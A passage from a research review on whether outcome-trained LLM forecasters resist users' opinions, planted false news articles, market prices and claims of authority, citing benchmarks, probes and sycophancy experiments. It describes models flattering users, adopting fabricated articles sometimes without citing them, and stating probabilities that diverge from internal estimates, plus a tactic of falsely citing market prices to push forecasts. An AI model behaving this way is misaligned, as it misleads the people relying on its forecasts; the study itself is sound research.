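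Betting odds combine many people's opinions into one number, which is usually a good estimate. An agent that finds the odds and moves its forecast toward them will tend to score well, so this training may well have rewarded deference to the crowd. Deferring in this way can be good forecasting, but it doesn't give the agent practice at resisting other people's opinions.

The table sets out what each model had in its training prompts and how the researchers tested it.

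| Trained model | Training prompts | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 14B Polymarket model | Yes-or-no question and earlier news | New Polymarket questions, simulated betting |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes-or-no question and earlier news | New generated questions, Metaculus questions |
| RLCR models | Factual question with eight paragraphs, or a maths problem | The same tasks, question sets on other subjects, agreement between repeated answers |
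| OpenForecaster-8B | Mostly open-ended questions, with background and up to five news extracts | New questions from other outlets, outside forecasting benchmarks, three academic benchmarks, consistency checks |
| FutureWorld agents | Yes-or-no question, with the agent doing its own web search | A common set of 500 questions, other answer formats |

### New subjects and new askers

The gains on science and trivia show that calibration can carry over to subjects the model never trained on. They don't establish that it also carries over to questions from a user who is pressing an opinion, because changing the subject leaves the task the same. A model trained on elections still has to read a chemistry question, judge how much it knows and state a number, and a habit of claiming less certainty helps in both subjects.

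Neutral prompts contain no opinion, so tests that use them can't show how far the minister's opinion would move the forecast, even if the tests cover many subjects.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies the same answer. This is, if anything, the opposite of flattery, but it means that good calibration on a model's own answers may not carry over to answers supplied by the user. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also lists calibration under changed conditions as a need for future work.

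The best argument for transfer is that a model may treat the user's opinion as just another claim in the text. If so, practice at weighing news reports might also help it weigh a minister's opinion. Shapira and colleagues found that models often shift toward an asserted answer whether or not the prompt presents it as the user's own belief. When a source described as reliable contradicted the user in the same prompt, the models gave the source's answer more often than the user's. News reports also quote predictions by politicians and analysts, so the forecasting models have probably had some practice with claims from interested parties.

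This is plausible, but a politician quoted in an article isn't the person who will read the answer. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether some agreement with users is accommodation, where the model goes along with the user without really revising its answer. Practice with quoted politicians would do less to reduce accommodation.

Training gains can also fail to transfer across much smaller changes, such as a change in question format. Chandak and colleagues found that training only on open-ended questions did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions raised the score on open-ended ones only from −0.009 to 0.004 (higher is better), while the same amount of open-ended training raised it to 0.086. Han and colleagues trained agents only on yes-or-no questions, and the agents did improve on a benchmark that included multiple-choice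 and numerical ones. Still, if changing the form of the answer is sometimes enough to block the gains, it would be optimistic to expect them to persist when the person asking changes.

### The closest thing to a direct test

Nobody appears to have published a test of how the same forecaster responds to a user's view before and after outcome training. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) comes closest. It builds on the Bayesian truth serum, a scheme that scores people partly on how well they predict others' answers. One of its experiments rewarded the model only for accurately forecasting a group's answers, with no penalty for agreeing with the user. The sycophancy score of SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, fell from 0.230 to 0.094 (p = 0.005).

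In this experiment, rewarding accurate prediction reduced sycophancy without targeting it. But the model was predicting answers, which can all share the same bias, rather than events such as whether a bill passes, which don't depend on anyone's answers. The result also comes from a single run on one small model. The sycophancy score on the validation questions rose from 0.18 to 0.22 before falling to 0.06, so a shorter run might have led to the opposite conclusion.

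*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes rewarding Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and then measuring its calibration on ordinary exam questions. Despite the title, expected calibration error (ECE) rose by only 0.006, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38). This result doesn't prove that calibration was unharmed. But if training a model to be sycophantic changes its calibration on neutral questions so little, then good calibration on those questions is weak evidence that a model isn't sycophantic.

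It is easy to test whether a user's opinion shifts a model's forecasts. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that game their rewards, includes questions such as how likely regulators are to approve a treatment that halts Alzheimer's disease by 2040. The model gets each question with no opinion attached, then from a user who believes it will happen, then from a sceptic. The benchmark measures how far the forecast moves toward 100% or 0% as a share of the distance available, so going from 60% to 80% counts as 50%. Forecasts from Anthropic's Fable and Opus 5 and Google's Gemini moved 1–7% of the way to 100% with the believer and 22–34% of the way to 0% with the sceptic. DeepSeek's moved 46–51% of the way in each case.

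If those averages applied to the minister's bill at 60%, the Anthropic and Google models would give the bill at most a 63% chance of passing when she said it would pass, and DeepSeek would give it about 80%. If an opponent said it would fail, the Anthropic and Google models would give it between 40% and 47%, and DeepSeek would give it about 30%.

The lopsided results for the Anthropic and Google models may partly reflect the unit of measurement. If a forecast starts at 20%, a shift of 0.4 in log-odds toward a believer raises it to 27%, which is 9% of the distance to 100%. The same shift toward a sceptic lowers it to 14%, which is 28% of the distance to 0%. If these models' neutral forecasts were mostly low, they could have produced similarly lopsided results while responding about equally to both users in log-odds.

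These are general-purpose models, and comparing them with each other can't isolate the effect of outcome training. But the trained Qwen3-32B, OpenForecaster-8B and their starting models are all free to download, so anyone with enough computing power could put the same questions to each trained model and the model it started from.

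## How forecasting models respond to a false article or a market price

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to mislead an outcome-trained forecaster, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, with a fake news article rather than a user's opinion. The company Eternis, where some of the researchers work, built the model from Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on the OpenForesight questions described in the previous section. The model answers an open-ended question and states the probability that its answer is right.

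### A fabricated article

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one misleading article for each of 489 questions, and the researchers added it to the prompt. The forecaster answered each question three times. Claude Sonnet then graded whether the forecaster cited the article in its reasoning and whether it accepted, weighed or rejected the article.

The forecaster adopted the false article and cited it on 81.2% of the questions. It mentioned the article but resisted it on 14.7%, and adopted it without mentioning it on 2.5%, or 12 questions. On the remaining 1.6%, it neither adopted nor mentioned the article. So if an aide slipped a false report into a minister's briefing papers, the model would probably rely on it, but its reasoning would probably show that it had.

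Silent adoption occurred on 2.9% of the questions where the article swayed the forecast. This figure is slightly low because a question counts as openly cited if any one of its three answers cites the article. Counting each answer separately raises it to 3.8%.

Sarfati and colleagues give no average size for the shift, so a typical false article may have moved the stated probability by 10 points or 40. They also expected the model to be harder to mislead when the prompt contained more genuine evidence, but don't report whether it was.

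Even a good forecaster might have changed its forecast in response to the false article. Suppose genuine reports that the opposition will back a bill appear before 40% of the bills that pass and 5% of the bills that fail. Such a report is 8 times as likely for a bill that passes, so it multiplies the odds of passage by 8 and should raise a forecast of 60% to 92%. If somebody plants false reports, indistinguishable from the genuine ones, about another 5% of the bills in each group, the ratio falls to 45/10, or 4.5, and the forecast should rise to 87%. Even if the false reports cover 30% of each group instead of 5%, the ratio is 2 and the forecast should still rise to 75%. A model that can't tell real reports from fakes should trust all of them less, but it would lose accuracy by ignoring them.

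Little in Eternis-Forecaster's training would have taught it to distrust the news in its prompt. Its training prompts contained retrieved news, and the researchers don't describe planting any fake articles in them. Relying on the prompt also tends to help. When the news passages mentioned the correct answer, the model was right 86–94% of the time, depending on the question set, against 26–33% when they didn't, though part of that gap may exist because questions whose answers are already in the news are easier anyway. Sarfati and colleagues consider it desirable for a forecaster to draw on the evidence in the prompt instead of guessing from memory, but the same habit makes it easy to mislead.

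They conclude that the model treats any plausible article as strong evidence regardless of quality. The test they describe doesn't establish this, because it didn't compare careful fabrications with crude ones, or false articles with true ones. If a model changed its forecast as much for an article full of obvious errors as for a well-sourced one, it would clearly be giving the bad article too much weight.

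The test also can't show whether forecasting training made the model more or less resistant, because Sarfati and colleagues don't report how the original Qwen3-8B responded to the false articles. They name it as a comparison model and test its calibration on maths problems. Training would seem to have helped if the original model had adopted 95% of the false articles, but to have done harm if it had adopted 60%.

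A news article also differs greatly from a user's opinion. The fake report about the opposition makes a factual claim that would change the bill's chances if it were true, while the minister's statement that she is sure contains no such claim. A model could give too much weight to news reports and none to her opinion, or it could detect the fake report and still flatter her.

### Shifts that the reasoning doesn't explain

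In a companion test, the researchers removed genuine articles one at a time from the prompts for 354 questions, for a total of 1,303 removals. They compared the average stated probability over three answers with and without each article. The average moved by more than 5 points in 460 cases. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it does between repeated answers to the same prompt. Across all removals, the size of the forecast shift was only weakly related to the change in reasoning (rank correlation 0.215).

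Taken at face value, this means that an article can influence a forecast without any sign of it in the reasoning. The minister could not rely on the reasoning to tell whether her opinion had influenced the forecast. But the researchers measured changes in reasoning by overlap in wording, which could miss a small but important edit.

Some of the 107 shifts may also be noise. If the stated probability has a standard deviation of 6.6 points between runs, the difference between two three-run averages will exceed 5 points about 35% of the time, even when removing the article had no effect. The same share of removals passed the cutoff in the experiment. If the model's answers vary less than this between runs, more of the shifts are real. A forecast that moved by chance would not be expected to come with different reasoning.

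The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that take as input the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. They trained the main probe on answers already marked right or wrong, without changing the forecasting model, to estimate the probability that a new answer was right. On the test questions, this probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's own stated probabilities. Answers that the model gave with 93% confidence were right only 70% of the time.

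The probe was no better than the stated probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, either measure would score the right one higher about 76% of the time. The probe did express the same information on a better-calibrated scale.

Probes were also better calibrated than stated probabilities on GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, two general-purpose models from Zhipu AI that the researchers did not train to forecast. The stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.287 on GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.255 on GLM-4.5-Air, compared with 0.054 and 0.102 for the probes. These gaps are much larger than Eternis-Forecaster's, so forecasting training may bring a model's stated probabilities closer to its internal estimates. This is weak evidence, because the models differ in many other ways.

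For the article tests, the researchers used a similar probe and checked whether its estimate moved with the forecast. Across the 1,792 removals and false articles, the sizes of the two shifts had a rank correlation of 0.565, and the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast 83.6% of the time. In the 107 cases where the reasoning stayed the same, the directions still matched 78.5% of the time. The estimate moved by an average of 0.065 in those cases, compared with 0.088 in cases where the forecast shifted equally far but the reasoning also changed.

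Sarfati and colleagues are generous in calling the probe a lie detector. Their comparison of 0.565 with 0.215 is uneven because the lower figure covers only removals. If the probe reads the same answers that supply the stated probabilities, a run that happens to come out more confident will raise both the probe's reading and the stated probability, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the missing article caused the shift.

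The agreement suggests that the false articles often changed the model's internal estimate as well as the number it stated. With flattery, the minister's opinion might raise the stated probability but not the probe's reading, and the model would then appear to be accommodating her without having changed its estimate. If both rose, the probe couldn't show whether her opinion deserved the weight the model gave it.

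Asking a forecasting model to think harder about a suspicious claim may not help much. In another experiment, the researchers had a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, answer without reasoning. It gave its usual answer on 67% of the test questions and stated nearly the same confidence. Reasoning improved its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points, so the model seems to form most of its forecast while reading the prompt.

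### A crowd worth following

With a market price, resistance is usually the mistake, because the price is good evidence about the outcome.

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) describes an early version of this test. GPT-4 and Claude 2 made forecasts, saw the median forecast of a human crowd, and then updated their own. The researchers checked whether accuracy improved, whether the models gave narrower ranges, and whether models that started further from the crowd moved further. A model would pass the last check if it always moved halfway toward whatever number it saw, even a made-up one.

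Prophet Arena is a benchmark that tests newer models on live events from Kalshi, an American prediction market. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gave every model the same news and the latest market prices. On 1,367 events, about three-quarters of them in sports, GPT-5 had an average Brier score of 0.184 (lower is better), the market 0.187 and Llama 4 Scout 0.219. GPT-5's lead over the market is within the margin of error, and its score partly reflects the market's own forecast, since it had seen the price.

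On a sample of 100 events, the researchers varied what information the models saw. Forecasts were worst with neither news nor prices and best with both. Forecasts made with prices alone were nearly as good on average but varied more in quality. With both, most models stayed close to the market price but were more cautious, especially when the price was near 0% or 100%. GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the price fairly closely, while Llama 4 Scout rarely went near 100% even when the price did.

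This caution may not have been a mistake. Yang and colleagues compared forecasts with prices only in markets that resolved yes, where any forecast below the price scores worse. If prices are calibrated, one in ten markets priced at 90% will resolve no, and the cautious forecast does better there. The Brier score also penalizes caution near certainty only slightly. If a market price of 97% is correct, a model that forecasts 90% has an expected score only 0.005 worse, even though the two forecasts differ by 1.28 in log-odds. Brier training therefore only weakly rewards a model for matching market prices near 0% or 100%.

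A good forecaster would also stick closer to the market price in the final hours than it did weeks earlier. Several leading models beat the market when the outcome was still far off, but the market did better near the end because traders reacted faster to breaking news.

Copying the crowd's forecast is hard to beat. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested this on 200 market questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Scores are on the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √average Brier score), where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the crowd scored 81.5, equivalent to a Brier score of 0.034. Murphy's agent saw the crowd's forecast, searched the web and combined five attempts. It scored 83.8, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Three outside systems that also used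 the crowd's forecast did not significantly beat copying it either.

A model can even score worse than the forecast it has been shown. Murphy's agent keeps a written summary of its current probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions, and updates it as it searches. Without the summary, versions built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 scored 78.9, 79.1 and 80.4. All three would have scored 81.5 by repeating the forecast in the prompt, though Murphy doesn't test whether these gaps are significant. Adding the summary raised the Gemini versions to 84.2 and 83.1 but lowered GPT-5.4 to 79.8.

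Murphy doesn't know exactly why the summary helped. It made the Gemini agents' repeated attempts agree much more closely, so writing down a running probability may have stopped them from drifting away from the crowd with every new web page. Better search queries are another possible explanation.

Another of Murphy's experiments gives some reason to think that models read too much into what they find. On 80 questions, Gemini 3 Flash rated how typical each batch of search results would be if the event were going to happen, and how typical if it weren't. Murphy converted the ratings into shifts in log-odds and added them to a starting forecast, which was the market price where one existed. The best version of this method worked best with every shift multiplied by 0.35, and the simplest version with every shift multiplied by 0.05. One reason for shrinking the shifts is to avoid double counting,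 since different searches turn up overlapping information. (Murphy chose the multipliers on the same 80 questions, so they are rough.)

### Telling a model what the price is for

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, tested whether instructions change how well a model uses a market price. They asked GPT-5.1 to forecast 856 Kalshi markets on whether a company would mention a particular word in its next earnings call. In the comparison below, the model always had recent news and the transcript of the company's previous call.

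| Forecast | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 without the price | 0.199 | 0.093 |
| GPT-5.1 with the price as one more piece of text | 0.167 | 0.071 |
| GPT-5.1 told to evaluate the price as a baseline and update it | 0.147 | 0.051 |
| Market price alone | 0.140 | 0.065 |
| 70% market price, 30% GPT-5.1's updated forecast | 0.139 | 0.067 |

Adding the market price to the prompt as plain text closed slightly more than half of the gap between the model's Brier score and the market's. Telling the model to treat the price as a baseline closed almost 90% of it. Both prompts contained the same price and other evidence, so the model apparently gave the price too little weight when it wasn't told how to use it. Underweighting the price is the opposite of sycophancy, but it is also a failure to judge how much weight somebody else's view deserves.

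Even with the instruction, GPT-5.1 had a worse Brier score than the market. The two were on opposite sides of 50% in 70 cases, and the market was right in 42 of them. When the price was above 70%, the model was right in only 1 of 14 disagreements. When the price was between 50% and 70%, it was right in 22 of 38, although that result could easily be luck.

Mixing the two forecasts produced the best Brier score in the table, but by only 0.001. Kim and colleagues give the market's score as 0.1402 in their tables and 0.1441 at one point in the text. That discrepancy is about four times the mixture's lead, so it's safer to conclude that the mixture roughly matched the market.

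### Following the crowd but not the fake

A good forecaster follows an informative crowd and discounts a planted claim, so researchers need to test for both. Suppose a model gives the minister's bill 60% on the neutral prompt. It should move to 80% if shown a reliable market price of 80%, but stay at 60% if shown a recognisably fake report. A credulous model that moves to 80% in both cases responds correctly to the price, but the fake report worsens its expected Brier score by 0.04. A stubborn model that stays at 60% in both cases responds correctly to the fake report, but ignoring the price worsens its expected score by the same amount. Testing only with fake reports would miss the stubborn model's error, and testing only with prices would miss the credulous model's.

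None of these researchers tested the same model with both a false article and a market price. Eternis-Forecaster's high rate of adopting false articles could mean that it relies on everything in the prompt, or only that it relies on news because news was usually reliable in training. Comparing its responses to a reliable price and an obviously unreliable one would help distinguish these explanations.

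As with users' opinions, a model is more likely to learn to discount planted claims if its training prompts include such claims, along with cues such as who published a report or whether other articles confirm it. Training only on reliable prices rewards the model for moving its forecast toward any number the prompt presents as a market price.

If a model has learned to follow market prices, users could have a new way to push its forecasts. A minister who wants a higher forecast for her bill might get further by falsely claiming that prediction markets put its chance of passing at 80% than by telling the model she is sure it will pass. The more strongly the model has learned to follow crowds, the more effective the false claim would be, unless the model can look up the price itself.

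## Whether the standing of the person matters

The minister could tell the model what office she holds instead of inventing a market price. Her office can be a good reason to raise the forecast, since she may know how members intend to vote or be able to change their minds. But most experiments on standing use exam questions, where a person's rank can't change the right answer and is at most a sign that they know it.

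### A professor, a friend and a dog

Guo and colleagues added the line "A professor thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?" to each question, or the same line with "my friend" or "my dog" in place of the professor. The questions came from MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, and the researchers picked the suggested option regardless of whether it was right. The models (Qwen 3.5-2B, Gemma 4-E2B and SmolLM3-3B) reasoned in writing before answering.

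The dog's suggestion raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by an average of 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma. The professor's raised them by 3.86 and 3.42. The friend's suggestion had nearly the same effect as the dog's.

Because the average shift in log-odds is about the same for any starting probability between 10% and 90%, it can be used to estimate the effect of a typical hint. Suppose that without a hint Qwen picks option A 30% of the time, B 40%, C 20% and D 10%. The log-odds of A are −0.85. If the dog favours A, its log-odds rise to 1.55, which corresponds to a probability of 83%. The other options keep their proportions to each other, so B falls to 10%, C to 5% and D to 2.5%. If the professor favours A, its probability rises to 95%. If A had started at 10%, the dog would have raised it to 55% and the professor to 84%.

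The shift varies a lot around this average from question to question. For the dog's hint, the standard deviation across questions was about 1.2 in Qwen and 1.4 in Gemma, roughly as large as the gap between the professor and the dog. Each model mostly gave way to the different sources on the same questions, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.89.

An opinion attributed to a dog would shift these models about three-fifths as much as one attributed to a professor. Removing all deference to rank would therefore leave most of the shift in place.

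### Stated reliability

Whether the professor deserves extra weight depends on how often professors are right, so Guo and colleagues ran another test that stated the source's accuracy outright. The prompt described a predictor that is correct with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If the option it names is right, it had probability r of naming it. If the option is wrong, it had probability (1 − r)/3. The ratio of the two gives

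warranted shift = ln(3r / (1 − r))

The formula for yes-or-no forecasts, ln(r/(1 − r)), has no factor of 3 because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. With four options, a source that guesses at random is right 25% of the time, so its suggestion warrants no shift. A source that does worse than guessing warrants a shift away from its answer.

The researchers tried nine accuracies on 200 questions each for Qwen and Gemma. The table gives seven of them.

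| Stated accuracy | Warranted shift | Qwen's shift | Gemma's shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | rule the answer out | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |
| 100% | accept the answer | 4.41 | 2.10 |

When the prompt described a predictor no better than chance, Qwen's rate of choosing the suggested answer rose from 49% to 85%, and Gemma's rose from 49% to 72%. Both models also moved toward the answer of a predictor described as never right. As stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the shift toward the suggested answer should grow by 5.89 in log-odds, but Qwen's grew by 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40.

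Qwen responds almost exactly as it should to a source that is 95% reliable, so a researcher who tested it only with reliable sources would conclude that it weighs advice very well.

The models can move away from an answer when the wording is blunt enough. When told that a professor thinks the answer is not X, Qwen's log-odds for X fell by 3.1 and Gemma's by 1.5. Both models responded to the direction of the sentence and largely ignored the number in it. The formula also assumes that a model believes the description, but a model might instead assume that any hint in an exam question is meant to help. Even a suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised the log-odds by about 0.44 in both models, and in some of their reasoning they treated it as an instruction. A warning not to trust a retrieved web excerpt cut its effect by one to two log-odds units, but in Qwen the professor's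 suggestion still added 1.71 and the dog's 0.99.

The same formula gives how reliable a source would have to be to justify each model's average shift. For the professor, the source would have to be right 94% of the time for Qwen and 91% for Gemma, which is generous but not unreasonable. For the dog, the figures are 79% for Qwen and 73% for Gemma.

### What training does to the gap between two users

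Guo and colleagues had no training checkpoints for these models, so they couldn't trace where the behavior came from. To look for a possible cause, they trained a small transformer from scratch on 800 artificial questions. Each question represented a random process with four possible answers. The model received only the question's ID number and, sometimes, a hint from a weak or strong source.

In the first phase, the model learned to imitate a teacher that used hints correctly. The weak source was right 25% of the time, so the teacher ignored it. The strong source was right about 47.5% of the time, which warrants adding 1 to the log-odds of the hinted answer. In the second phase, the model earned the same reward for choosing the hinted answer whichever source gave it, with a penalty for departing from its first-phase behaviour. Under perfect optimisation, this would add 1.67 to the log-odds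 of the hinted answer for both sources.

After 5,000 updates, the model moved substantially toward the weak source's answers, although they still carried no information. Equal rewards had taught it to follow both sources, but it still moved further toward the strong source's answers.

The formula A + B − C from earlier in the report separates the model's original response to a hint (A), the change that training makes on the hinted prompt (B) and the drift on the neutral prompt (C). In this experiment, the shifts for the two sources had a correlation of about 0.80 across questions. When the researchers added C back, leaving only A + B, the correlation fell to 0.32. Much of what looked like a question's general susceptibility to hints was therefore drift in the neutral answer, which is subtracted equally from the shifts for both sources. In a second version, where the teacher already trusted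 hints more on some questions than on others, adding C back lowered the correlation only from 0.91 to 0.87.

This shows that rewarding a model for following hints can produce the pattern, but it doesn't show that such rewards produced it in Qwen or Gemma. The researchers also chose the 5,000-update checkpoint because its curves resembled those of the language models.

Outcome training on neutral prompts reverses the arrangement. It changes the neutral forecast on purpose, and any change in how the model responds to an opinion is a side effect. But C is the same whoever the user is, because the neutral prompt contains no opinion. It drops out when two users are compared:

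gap after training = (A for the minister − A for an intern) + (B for the minister − B for an intern)

Suppose the minister's yes originally adds 1.5 to the log-odds and an intern's adds 0.5. Training then lowers the neutral forecast by 0.6 and the forecast on both opinion prompts by 0.4. The shifts become 1.7 and 0.7, so the gap is still 1. Training on neutral prompts can narrow the gap only if it changes the forecasts on the minister's and intern's prompts by different amounts, which its reward does not directly encourage. Halving all log-odds, as in the earlier example of an overconfident model, would halve the gap.

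### Experts who are always wrong

Larger models can be much harder to sway. In *PARROT*, Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025) put 1,302 MMLU questions to 22 models, once plainly and once ending with a user who claimed to be an expert and endorsed a wrong answer. On medical questions, for example, the user claimed to be an experienced physician who was confident in that answer.

The main measure is how often a model gave the expert's answer. This includes questions where the model had already given the same wrong answer before the expert spoke. The last column of the table leaves those questions out.

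| Model | Accuracy without claim | Accuracy with claim | Gave the expert's answer | Switched to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-1.5B | 44% | 4% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 18% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 81% | 50% | 44% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 76% | 10% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 93% | 4% | 1% |

GPT-4 also became confident in its new answers. The average probability it assigned to the expert's wrong option rose by 69 percentage points, compared with 2 points for GPT-4.1.

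Some of the switching by weak models may have been sensible, because the models had no information showing that these particular experts were always wrong. If confident physicians are right 80% of the time on such questions, a physician's endorsement multiplies the odds of an option by 12. A model that assigns 44% to its own answer and splits the rest evenly should then raise the physician's option to 73% and switch, while one that assigns 92% to its own answer should raise the physician's option only to about 25% and not switch.

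PARROT can't show how much the credentials mattered, because none of its prompts made the same claim without a credential. If the models it tested resemble the small ones that accepted claims attributed to a dog, much of the effect came from the claim itself.

A person's standing can shift a model's probabilities without changing its answer. Suppose a model assigns 98% probability to the right answer and 0.7% to the expert's wrong answer. If the expert's standing adds 1.46 to the log-odds of the wrong answer, as much as the gap between professor and dog in Qwen, that answer's probability rises to 3% and the model's choice stays the same. The same shift would take a forecast for the minister's bill from 60% to 87%. GPT-5's excellent result on exam questions is therefore compatible with a large shift on questions where it is unsure, which are the kind people ask forecasters.

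### Why results on expertise differ

In several experiments, models were influenced more by people of higher rank. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 models on questions in maths, law and medicine, each with a hint attributing an answer to someone at one of four levels of expertise. On one set of medical questions, a small DeepSeek-R1 model was right 54% of the time with no hint. A wrong hint lowered its accuracy by 2 percentage points when attributed to a first-year medical student, 3 for a third-year student, 9 for a chief resident and 36 for a board-certified physician. A correct hint from the physician raised accuracy by 38 points, so expertise affected the model's answers whether the hint was right or wrong. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) found a similar gradient in three other models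 of 8 to 9 billion parameters.

But *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that users' claims of expertise had little effect, while changing "they believe" to "I believe" had a larger one. Wording probably explains part of the disagreement with Mammen and colleagues, who described the expert in the third person, as a fact about the scenario. Any user could write "I am an expert," so a sensible reader would discount the claim.

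A test can also miss the effect of standing if it covers too narrow a range of ranks. In the DeepSeek example, most of the damage came with the last step, from resident to physician, so comparing two kinds of student would have shown almost no effect. Recording only the top answer can hide an effect too. In the earlier example, where option A started at 30%, the dog's hint and the professor's both made A the most likely answer, so this scoring would have shown no difference between them.

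Prompt layout may explain some of the differences. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) moved an authority's wrong claim from the start of the prompt to the end without changing a word, and sycophancy rose in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 percentage points. Guo, Mammen, Celebi and their colleagues all put the claim after the question, where it seems to have the most influence.

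The measurements also vary in quality. Mammen and colleagues read answers directly from the models' output probabilities, without letting the models reason, and many models did little better than guessing on maths. Qwen-2.5-14B's maths accuracy rose by 11 points when a professor endorsed a wrong answer, which is hard to explain as a response to the professor.

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) tested how models respond to the same wrong answer when it comes from a user claiming to be a domain expert and when a note attributes it to a "verified source". On trivia questions with free-form answers, the note overturned 45–88% of initially correct answers in seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4. In most models, the note had more influence than the user. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted both. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the user was only "pretty sure" while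 the source was described as verified, but it shows that a model can resist users and still be easy to mislead.

Deference to sources and deference to users also seem to be partly separate inside the models. Kumar and Chopra identified one pattern of activity associated with endorsement by a source and another with endorsement by a user, then removed each in turn. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 70 percentage points and with wrong users by 17. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 11 points and with wrong users by 42. In two other models, each removal also mainly reduced the matching kind of agreement, but in a fourth the effects did not separate clearly.

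This makes it seem less likely that practice at weighing news reports will teach a forecaster to weigh its user's opinions. The smaller effects suggest that some of the benefit might carry over, but a developer could train away most of a model's credulity toward articles and leave its deference to the minister largely intact.

### Adviser or debating partner

A model's role may change how it responds to information about the user. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, wrote user profiles of 100–150 words covering age, education, employment, social class and personality. Nine models answered with and without a profile, and a judge model picked the answer that showed more of a given quality. If it picked the answer written with a profile 50% of the time, the profile made no difference to that quality.

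When users asked for personal advice, answers written with the user's profile were more accepting of the user's framing than those written without it in only 27% of pairs. Knowing more about the user made the models more willing to challenge the question. For moral disputes from a Reddit forum, the figure was 51%. When the model was debating the user, the answer written with the profile was more open to the user's view in 70% of pairs. In one model, replacing the profile with a description of Washington, DC removed the effect, so extra text alone wasn't the cause.

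Kelley and Riedl conclude that personalisation makes a model more independent as an adviser and less independent as a peer. That would suit the minister, who wants an adviser, but the two roles were tested with different questions and measures. In the advice task, the researchers treated hedging as a matter of tone. In the debates, the judge counted similar hedging, such as "might" and "perhaps", as openness, so a debater that became more polite would have scored as less independent.

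Kelley and Riedl's longer conversations are better evidence, because the judge looked for an actual change of position. Over ten rounds of debate between two copies of Qwen3-235B, giving the defender a profile of its opponent did not significantly increase reversals, but arguments built on the opponent's supposed personal experience did. The same happened when a user with a long-term goal kept pressing for an easier option that would undermine that goal. Kelley and Riedl class this as a peer conversation, but their prompts describe the model as designed to help a client reach the goal, so it may show that models also give way when acting as advisers.

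The part of the experiment closest to forecasting used law and philosophy questions with known answers, where the user strongly believed a wrong answer. The profiles did not systematically make the models agree more with the user on these questions. But the profiles varied education and social class at random, and the comparison averages across all of them, so it can't show whether high-status users had more influence than low-status ones.

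A short profile may also understate the influence of a regular user. In *Extended AI Interactions Shape Sycophancy and Perspective Mimesis*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students at American colleges and used them as context for moral disputes from the same Reddit forum. With that context, Claude 4 Sonnet's share of overly agreeable answers rose 12 points to 71%, while GPT-4.1 Mini's rose 2 points from 89%. Kelley and Riedl had found no consistent change in how much blame the models gave the user. The students' conversations averaged about 34,000 tokens (word fragments), and a minister who consults the same assistant daily would soon build up a history that long.

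### Ministers and executives as users

Nobody appears to have published a test that gives the user the title of an office-holder or executive and changes nothing else. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) comes closest, but it assigns ranks to two models working together. When the models were equally capable, the rank labels led one to defer more than the other. Actual ability mattered more. A weaker model deferred 34 percentage points more often when its partner was stronger than when its partner was an equal. When the weaker model had the higher rank, the labels no longer had an effect, and both models deferred about 75% of the time.

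If users' titles worked in the same way, they would matter less once the model had better evidence of what the person knows. A forecasting model rarely has such evidence about a minister, and her title may be informative. In the earlier invented example, ministers' declarations about their own bills warranted a shift of 1.10. If a minister's office and confidence together moved the forecast by 1.4, most of that shift would be justified for her own bill, but all of it would be excessive for a court ruling that she can't influence and knows nothing special about. A test that used only one kind of question could make the same model look well calibrated or too deferential, depending on which kind it used.

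## Whether models that know more say what they know under pressure

The minister's office might buy the most accurate model and hope it is also the most candid. That would make sense if more accurate models tended to be more candid, however they were trained.

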